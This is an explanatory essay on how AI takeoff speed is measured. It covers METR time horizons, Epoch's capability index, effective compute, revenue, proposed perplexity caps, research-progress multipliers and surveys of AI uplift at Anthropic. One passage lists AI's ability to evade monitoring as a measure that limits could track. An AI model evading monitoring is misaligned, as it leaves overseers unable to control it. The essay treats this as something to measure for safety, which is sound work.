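METR's tasks can't yet show which forecast is right, because the two forecasts differ most at lengths METR had no tasks for. A passage reposted by 53AI gives METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, as "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Todd extrapolated from other tests to a time horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's set took 30 hours.

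### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group, combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing people who sit different exams. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

Score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the known scores. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains, developers don't have to run every model on every benchmark. Epoch can therefore add harder tests as models master the old ones.

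The formula also determines how far apart the models are. If *α* is 1, models that score 50%, 73% and 88% are equally spaced, one unit apart. Other S-shaped curves space them differently. With the complementary log-log curve, a common alternative, the second improvement is 25% smaller than the first, and with that curve's mirror image it is 14% larger. So the same three scores can show steady, slowing or accelerating progress, depending on the curve.

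This probably matters less when the index combines many benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks may matter more. People design new ones to tell the latest models apart, often in mathematics and coding, where those models are strongest, so progress could appear to speed up partly because the tests have changed. Epoch AI itself cautions that there may have been less acceleration on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

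The size of a point is arbitrary. On an earlier version of the scale, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, according to Epoch AI. On the current version, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored 137. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

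Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, but switching to a different measure can. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while progress on METR's time horizon accelerated by only 40% in October 2024.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which METR has used to estimate how much the company's progress has accelerated. Todd reported that Mythos Preview represented about six months' worth of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but was roughly on trend on Epoch's. He guessed that the results differed because Anthropic's index contained more coding and other long tasks. A commenter replied that the Epoch figure was only converted from Anthropic's, so both results came from the same data. Whether Mythos was ahead of trend depended on how people converted the scores and which companies' models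 they compared it with.

### Effective compute

Effective compute, the training computation adjusted for better algorithms, depends on the choice of test, even though it seems to avoid arbitrary points. Calculating it requires deciding when two models are equally capable. If a new training method needs a tenth of the computation to reach the same level in mathematics but half to reach the same level in writing, effective compute has risen tenfold as measured by mathematics and twofold as measured by writing.

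In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The models had trained on different data, so Patel and Han couldn't fairly compare them by how well they predicted one fixed text. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. A different set of benchmarks might have given different numbers.

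One big advantage of effective compute is that rescaling the capability score doesn't change it, because calculating it only requires knowing when models are equally capable. In the example of the five models, effective compute would be the same whether the company counted right answers or minutes. But a tenfold increase in effective compute could bring either a large or a small gain in what AI can do.

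The AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of ECI points. Its August 2026 model starts from an ECI score of 161 that rises by 15 points a year. If effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the ECI rises in a straight line, and it curves upwards only if that growth speeds up.

Nobody has tested this convenient assumption far above today's scores. If each extra point became harder to gain, the forecast ECI would rise more slowly even if AI research went just as fast. The group's website now shows the ECI by default instead of effective compute, partly because the group doubts that a single quantity of training compute still determines what a model can do.

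### Revenue

Revenue has a natural unit, and Todd likes it because companies can't easily inflate it the way they can a benchmark score. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. In December 2025, it estimated that the leading companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year by the end of 2031, close to today's world output.

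Revenue also depends on how much computing power companies use to serve customers instead of training models, their profit margins, and how strongly they compete. Cheaper AI could be more useful but earn less. A chip shortage could let companies raise prices and earn more without making AI more useful.

The growth rate of total revenue can rise even when no company's growth rate does. Suppose one company earns $90 million and triples its revenue each year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold each year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total.

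Todd thought something similar might explain the recent figures. Revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold on an annualized basis in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If Anthropic had been growing partly by taking customers from its competitors, its growth would slow once it had taken most of the market.

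The ECI can mislead in the same way, because the highest score may come from a different company each year. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread started in 2024), nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, so the leading score's rate of growth did not quadruple.

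### Perplexity as a limit on superintelligence

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by how well they predict text. The test uses a base model, which has learned from a large body of text but has not yet been through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good results. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to what actually comes next. Its log-perplexity, or "loss", is the average of −ln *p*, so lower is better.

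OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68–0.70.

Equal drops in loss don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. Even a perfect model couldn't predict every line of code, so loss has a floor, though nobody knows exactly where it is. If the floor were 0.60, a drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while a drop of the same size from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half.

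*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ECI shows no matching break. One possible explanation, suggested by METR researchers, is that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which loss doesn't measure, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The break may also reflect OpenAI's circumstances more than AI progress in general. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so several delayed improvements may have arrived together.

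On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* using such a measure to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could raise a limit as safety methods and human abilities improved, but they would have to show adequate safeguards to go beyond it. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

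Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but objected that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
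| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores differ by 22 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses, with AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which should make it better, but it also has a lower AECI score. No rescaling can convert one measure into the other, because they rank the models in a different order.

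Kaplan also objected that developers could change their loss by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. A limit that applied only to loss would also give them a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan said "may be a more dangerous path" (The Rupture Brief, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026).

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much AI could still improve under a limit on perplexity, using data on reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, the ECI rose about half as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) as the best score for downloadable models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, especially once companies had a strong reason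 to find other ways to improve their models.

The companies' losses aren't directly comparable either, because each tests its models on its own code. Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves. Even that comparison works only if both sets of code become easier to predict at a similar rate as models improve.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, AI's ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. That would make it harder to get around a limit by improving a model in a way that one measure doesn't capture. Developers would still have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

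### What survives a change of scale

Neither the order of events nor the date on which AI crosses a fixed threshold depends on the scale. Model C comes before model D whether the company counts right answers, minutes or the ratio of right to wrong answers. Thirty right answers, eight minutes and a ratio of 1 all describe model C, so AI reaches that level in year 3 on every scale. The time between two thresholds is therefore a sound measure of takeoff speed, provided that people agree on the thresholds. But if AI takes two years to cross the gap between one pair of thresholds and one year to cross the next, whether progress has sped up depends on the relative sizes of the gaps, which vary with the scale.

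The choice of scale also doesn't affect whether a model is better than a person. If the best human expert answers 30 questions, model D is better than that person on every scale. But the scale does affect how much better the model is, and some definitions of superintelligence depend on that.

Suppose the median professional answers 20 questions correctly and the best answers 30, and an AI counts as superintelligent when it is twice as far above the best as the best is above the median. The AI then needs 50 right answers, so model E qualifies in year 5. If capability is measured in minutes instead, the median professional reaches 4 and the best reaches 8, so the AI needs 16, and model D qualifies a year earlier. The AI Futures Project's hypothetical pool of researchers from parallel Earths avoids this dependence on the scale, because a person's rank in a population is the same on every scale.

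The date when models cross a fixed capability threshold can depend on the test used, because different tests can rank the same models differently. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about two months before o3, and GPT-4.5 was the better model by loss but not by AECI. OpenAI therefore passed o3's level before releasing o3 if capability is measured by loss, but not if it is measured by AECI.

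## How many times faster AI research runs with AI's help

Forecasters can also define takeoff speed by how much AI speeds up its own development. The usual measure is the AI research progress multiplier, which in *AI 2027* is the factor by which AI shortens years of human work to months.

### What the multiplier compares

A company's multiplier is *N* if it would need *N* weeks without AI's help to make the software progress it now makes in one week with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold computing power almost fixed in both cases, letting the company use at most about 1% more of it to try out new algorithms. Buying chips can make AI improve faster, but it doesn't raise the multiplier.

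The version of the company without AI's help still has AI models, because its researchers need them to experiment on. Both versions may study models and use them to generate training data in a fixed way, but only the version with AI's help may use AI to choose experiments, carry them out or improve the training process. This line is hard to draw in practice. For example, asking a model for a million practice problems is routine data generation, but asking it to work out which problems would teach its successor most is using it to do research.

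The comparison also depends on the assumed number of human researchers. If a company hired fewer people because AI did their work, using only the remaining staff in the comparison would make AI's contribution look larger. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead assume the workforce a leading company would have had if hiring had followed its earlier trend. No such company exists, so nobody can observe *N* directly.

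Very large multipliers are harder to interpret. A multiplier of 100 means a century of human research happens in a year. But if AI makes a discovery that people would never have made alone, the multiplier is infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland aren't sure how to handle this. They suggest reading a multiplier of a million as a loose average over some fields where AI is 1,000 times as fast and others where the multiplier is far higher or infinite.

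### From a faster task to faster AI progress

People quote four different numbers for how much AI speeds things up, and the same AI can score 10 on one and barely more than 1 on another. Suppose AI makes coding ten times as fast and helps with nothing else:

| Quantity | Assumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on coding tasks | | 10 |
| Uplift of a researcher | Coding was half the job | 1.8 |
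| Multiplier on software progress | Labour and computing power matter equally | 1.35 |
| Multiplier on all AI progress | Software supplies half of progress | 1.17 |

A coding speed-up converts into a smaller speed-up for the whole job. If a ten-hour job includes five hours of coding, and AI cuts the coding to half an hour, the job takes 5.5 hours and the researcher is 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the rest of the job would still take five hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 2. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

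Uplift can also be lower than the time savings imply, because people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported a median speed-up of 3x but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that a company could get around a bottleneck by choosing better experiments. If AI picked experiments that were three times as informative, research could go three times as fast even if each one took as long to run as before.

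Kokotajlo and Lifland used similar reasoning to estimate that making coding about 100 times as fast would make software progress five times as fast. With almost instant coding, a company could give all its chips to its most important project, since that project would no longer leave them idle while people wrote code. They guessed that this would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. They also estimated lesser speedups from smaller experiments, fewer wasted runs and more elaborate tests, and applied a small reduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The factors multiply to 5.8, which they rounded down to 5. Each factor is a guess, and the same method gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high, so they used 25 instead.

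The second conversion allows for computing power. A common assumption is that

Software progress = *L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *C*<sup>1−*a*</sup>

where *L* is labour, *C* is the computing power available for research, and *a* is between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.5 and *C* stays fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress √10, or about 3.2, times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply a similar value of *a*. If researchers worked 30 times as fast on the same chips, they would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. Based on two informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would cut progress per hour of work to 22% of its normal rate. Overall progress would then be about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22), which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.55. This is weak evidence, since one of the polls had six respondents.

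The effect of a rise in *L* also depends on whether people work faster (which researchers call "serial" uplift) or there are more of them ("parallel" uplift). Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that having 30 times as many researchers, on top of the 30-fold speed, would only triple progress again.

The formula implies that enough labour can always make up for scarce chips. That may be wrong if labour and computing power are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. An elasticity of 1 gives the formula above, and 0 means that neither input can replace the other. If AI research had an elasticity of 0.7, and the two inputs started with equal weight, ten times as much labour would make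 progress 2.4 times as fast, and unlimited labour would make it only about five times as fast.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity for AI research from ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but the results are inconclusive.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the usual amount of computing power but fewer and slower researchers. They argue that if this company would make much less progress than a real one, a company with far more and faster researchers should make much more. I doubt this settles the matter. With a tenth of the labour, progress falls to 32% of its normal rate under the first formula and to 24% with an elasticity of 0.7. The slow company does badly in both cases, even though an elasticity of 0.7 puts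 a ceiling on the fast company's progress and the first formula does not.

For the last conversion, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that about half of AI progress comes from software and the rest from growth in training compute. If software progress becomes five times as fast and compute keeps growing at its old rate, total progress is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 3 times as fast. If compute stops growing, total progress is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 times as fast.

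*My picture of the present in AI* applies all these steps to a realistic case and estimates that when engineering is 1.6 times as fast, AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used this figure in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, published in July, to argue that individual researchers at Anthropic probably became more than twice as productive with AI's help.

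Kwa assumes a researcher's output is code<sup>*β*</sup> × other work<sup>1−*β*</sup>, where *β* is the share of time spent on coding before AI. If *β* is 0.5 and AI helps only with coding, producing eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.83.

This is higher than the limit of 2 under Amdahl's law, which applies when research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, if coding took no time, researchers could do twice as much other work and would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much. Either extra code is useful without a matching amount of other work, or much of what they wrote had little value.

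Kwa takes the first view, and finds that the estimate then barely depends on how easily code can replace other work:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up in coding needed to explain the data | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If coding and other research work are poor substitutes, people move their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast to produce that much code. If they are good substitutes, people spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up could produce the same amount. These two effects nearly cancel when code output has risen by about *e*<sup>2</sup>, or 7.4 times, which is close to the eightfold increase used here. The estimate would be less stable with a very different increase in code.

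The estimate depends much more on *β*, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The uplift is 2 if the share was a third, and 1.7 if it was a quarter.

The estimate also depends on whether the new code is as good as the old. Kwa thinks AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, a rough central figure, leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which implies an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. But if AI makes researchers' other work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

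Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but that Kwa puts too much weight on one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush says, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold "and then the argument falls apart". Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also unsure whose work the figure covers. Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the past year, which could include people who aren't researchers.

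I think the argument is stronger evidence against a strict bottleneck than for an uplift above 2. After Rush's corrections, the amount of useful code still slightly more than doubles, but few people now read the code, so even larger corrections would be plausible.

An uplift of 2.83 is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa uses a conversion from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, which raises uplift to the power *a* = 0.55 to get the software multiplier. An uplift of 2.83 gives a multiplier of 2.83<sup>0.55</sup> = 1.77, and a multiplier of 2 would require an uplift of 3.5.

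Doubling "overall progress" is much harder if it includes the half that comes from growth in training compute. It would require a software multiplier of 3 and an uplift of about 7.4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making labour four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, which falls between the two readings. A company that promises to act when AI doubles its pace of progress should therefore say whether it counts progress from compute growth.

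The multiplier can also stay low while progress becomes very fast. Kwa imagines that a company's computing power grows eightfold in two years while uplift reaches 3.5. By the same formula, research would then go 5.1 times as fast if new ideas did not get harder to find. Only a factor of 2 would come from AI's help, and the rest from the extra chips.

### Extrapolating uplift to the Automated Coder

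In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used uplift to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no benefit, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. The simplest version of their method needs three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates are:

- AI makes coding at the leading companies 2 times as fast today.
- Uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months.
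- The Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20.

Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes log<sub>2</sub> 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

Changing the doubling time has a large effect on the wait, which is 15 months if the doubling time is 3.5 months and 34 months if it is 8. Today's uplift matters less. Starting from 1.5 instead of 2 halves today's benefit (the uplift minus 1), so reaching the threshold takes one more doubling, or five months.

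The doubling time is also hard to estimate. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 for one model and 4 for another seven months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend in capability. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought growth was slower. The two surveys are not very comparable, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

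The threshold of 20 is also a judgement. The median in the group's full model is 32, which would add about three and a half months. A commenter raised the more basic problem that uplift measures how much AI helps programmers, while the Automated Coder has to work without them. An AI that made every programmer 100 times as fast could still be useless without anyone to direct it. The extrapolation therefore assumes that AI learns to do the remaining human part of the job at about the time uplift reaches 20.

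### Years of progress per calendar year

Another way to define takeoff speed is by compression, or how many years of progress at an earlier pace fit into one calendar year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years.

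A software multiplier can be converted into compression, the number of years of normal AI progress that happen in one year. If software normally supplies half of progress, a software multiplier of 5 gives three years of progress in one year, as long as compute keeps growing at its usual rate. If compute stopped growing, the multiplier would have to be 6 to give the same three years.

Compression measures the total progress in a period, so it doesn't show how the multiplier changed from moment to moment. A year in which progress is always three times as fast as normal contains three years of normal progress. So does a year in which progress is normal for ten months and 13 times as fast for the last two. Both count as the same takeoff speed, but people would have much less time to react in the second case.

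A speedup estimate also has to specify the earlier pace it is measured against. Progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in 2024, so three years of progress at the newer pace would take nearly six at the older one. A forecaster who doesn't name the baseline could therefore be off by almost a factor of two.

Cotra's measure of physical technology, from the blog Planned Obsolescence, is also a form of compression. It counts how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years, happen in one year. If AI brings 100 years of such progress each year, a country six months ahead in AI has technology 50 years more advanced than its rival's, but at two years of progress per year, the same lead makes its technology only one year more advanced.

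### Self-sustaining acceleration

A high multiplier can speed up progress once without making it keep accelerating. This would happen if AI made research five times as fast and never helped more than that. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration".

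In a July note, METR (2026), which employs two of the paper's authors, explained why the paper avoids the more familiar term "recursive self-improvement". Some people use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, and others only when growth becomes faster than exponential. Anthropic uses it for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. An AI could do that even if each successor took longer to build than the last, and progress could accelerate while people still did some of the work.

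The paper's criterion concerns algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Let *E* be the percentage by which the rate of improvement in *A* rises when *A* itself rises by 1%. If *E* stays constant, each doubling of *A* takes 2<sup>1−*E*</sup> times as long as the one before:

| *E* | Time for the next doubling, if the last took 12 months | Progress |
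|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | Slows down |
| 1 | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | Self-sustaining acceleration |

At 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They expect *E* to change over time, so acceleration today does not have to lead to an explosion.

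*E* is the sum of two effects. The first is that past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this effect alone is well below 1. The second is that better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find still better algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if *E* is greater than 1.

Acceleration may stop early if AI can improve only part of the system. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces that process's computing needs to zero, training still needs half the original computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also point out that AI might get rapidly better at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without getting much better at other work in the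 economy.

To estimate whether acceleration is already self-sustaining, they rearrange the condition as a product of three numbers:

Return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They put the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They put the third at 6.5, which is about how many ECI points a model gains when the logarithm of its effective compute rises by one. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

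Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was little firm evidence that AI sped up engineering. If uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, it was multiplied by 4<sup>1/16</sup> with each point, a gain of about 9%. That is below the threshold, even though the reported uplift is probably too high.

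An average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If uplift rose only to 1.25 over the first ten points and then to 4 over the last six, the recent gain would be 21% a point. But that figure counts only labour, and with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, research effort would have risen by about 11% a point, which is still too little.

The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort has still tripled each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7% a point. The 9% average would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the 5% that remains after allowing for computing power would not.

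## Measuring the acceleration of AI research inside companies

Whether AI is already accelerating its own development depends on how much it helps researchers. Most estimates of this rely on self-reported productivity. A randomized trial is more reliable because it compares similar work done with and without AI.

### Randomized trials

METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because AI tools have improved a lot since then, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

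METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial was no longer producing reliable results. In the raw results, from more than 800 tasks, returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

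The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to one hour each and the other seven to nine hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from a trial, the trial will show a saving of only 10%.

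METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection bias worse. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR concluded that its estimates of the speed-up were probably too low, but that the data were only very weak evidence of its true size.

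Each way of fixing the trial has a drawback. METR could pay people more to take part in a shorter experiment, or give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would be less like their normal work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### Asking workers about speed and value

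Surveys are cheaper than experiments that require people to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. They reported a median speed-up of 3x, but a median gain in value of only 1.4x to 2x.

The range for value comes from three versions of the question. METR asked people how many months they would have needed without AI to do work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. METR designed the third version to match the first, so someone who would have needed two months should say they would have produced half the value. The answers to the first and third versions differed noticeably, so people probably don't have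 a precise number in mind.

AI can increase the speed of someone's work much more than its value. Suppose someone works a 40-hour week. In 30 of those hours, they use AI to do usual work that would have taken 45 hours without it. In the other 10, they use AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 200 hours by hand but are worth only as much as five hours of usual work without AI. They have done 245 hours' worth of tasks in 40 hours, so they worked about six times as fast. But the value of their work has risen only 1.25-fold, from the equivalent of 40 hours of usual work without AI to 50.

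Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the slowdown METR measured in early 2025, although that study involved different people and tasks.

Other details suggest that the answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR suggests that companies ask managers, who may judge the value of other people's work more accurately.

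### Anthropic's staff surveys and code counts

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about several models, but the samples were small. It asked fewer than 20 people about Claude Opus 4.5 and about Opus 4.6, and then polled 130 people on Slack about Claude Mythos Preview. According to wunan, a LessWrong user, heavy users in one of the earlier surveys reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean of more than 3. In a small sample, a few high answers can raise the mean this much.

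In May 2026, METR reviewed how Anthropic had used one of these surveys in its February risk report, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

It is unclear what the uplift of 4 in the poll about Mythos Preview means. On one straightforward reading, suggested by Redwood Research, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered an uplift that large very unlikely. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys may instead consider how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. That measure would count all 200 hours of charts and dashboards in the example above.

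Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic contributors each merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second. Kwa argues that AI's wordier style can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

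By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting an average speed-up of about 12x from the company's most capable internal model, based on informal Slack polls in which they voted by emoji. METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and by then it had a more direct way to gauge Anthropic's pace.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of the question so far. METR's researchers had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The researchers interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR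 took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The researchers saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not test those models themselves. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they also learned when most employees first got access to each model. That let them place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Outsiders who go by public release dates can miss months of progress inside the company.

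Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR estimated that since October 2025 its score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

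The interval understates the estimate's uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which affect how far apart the scores are. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

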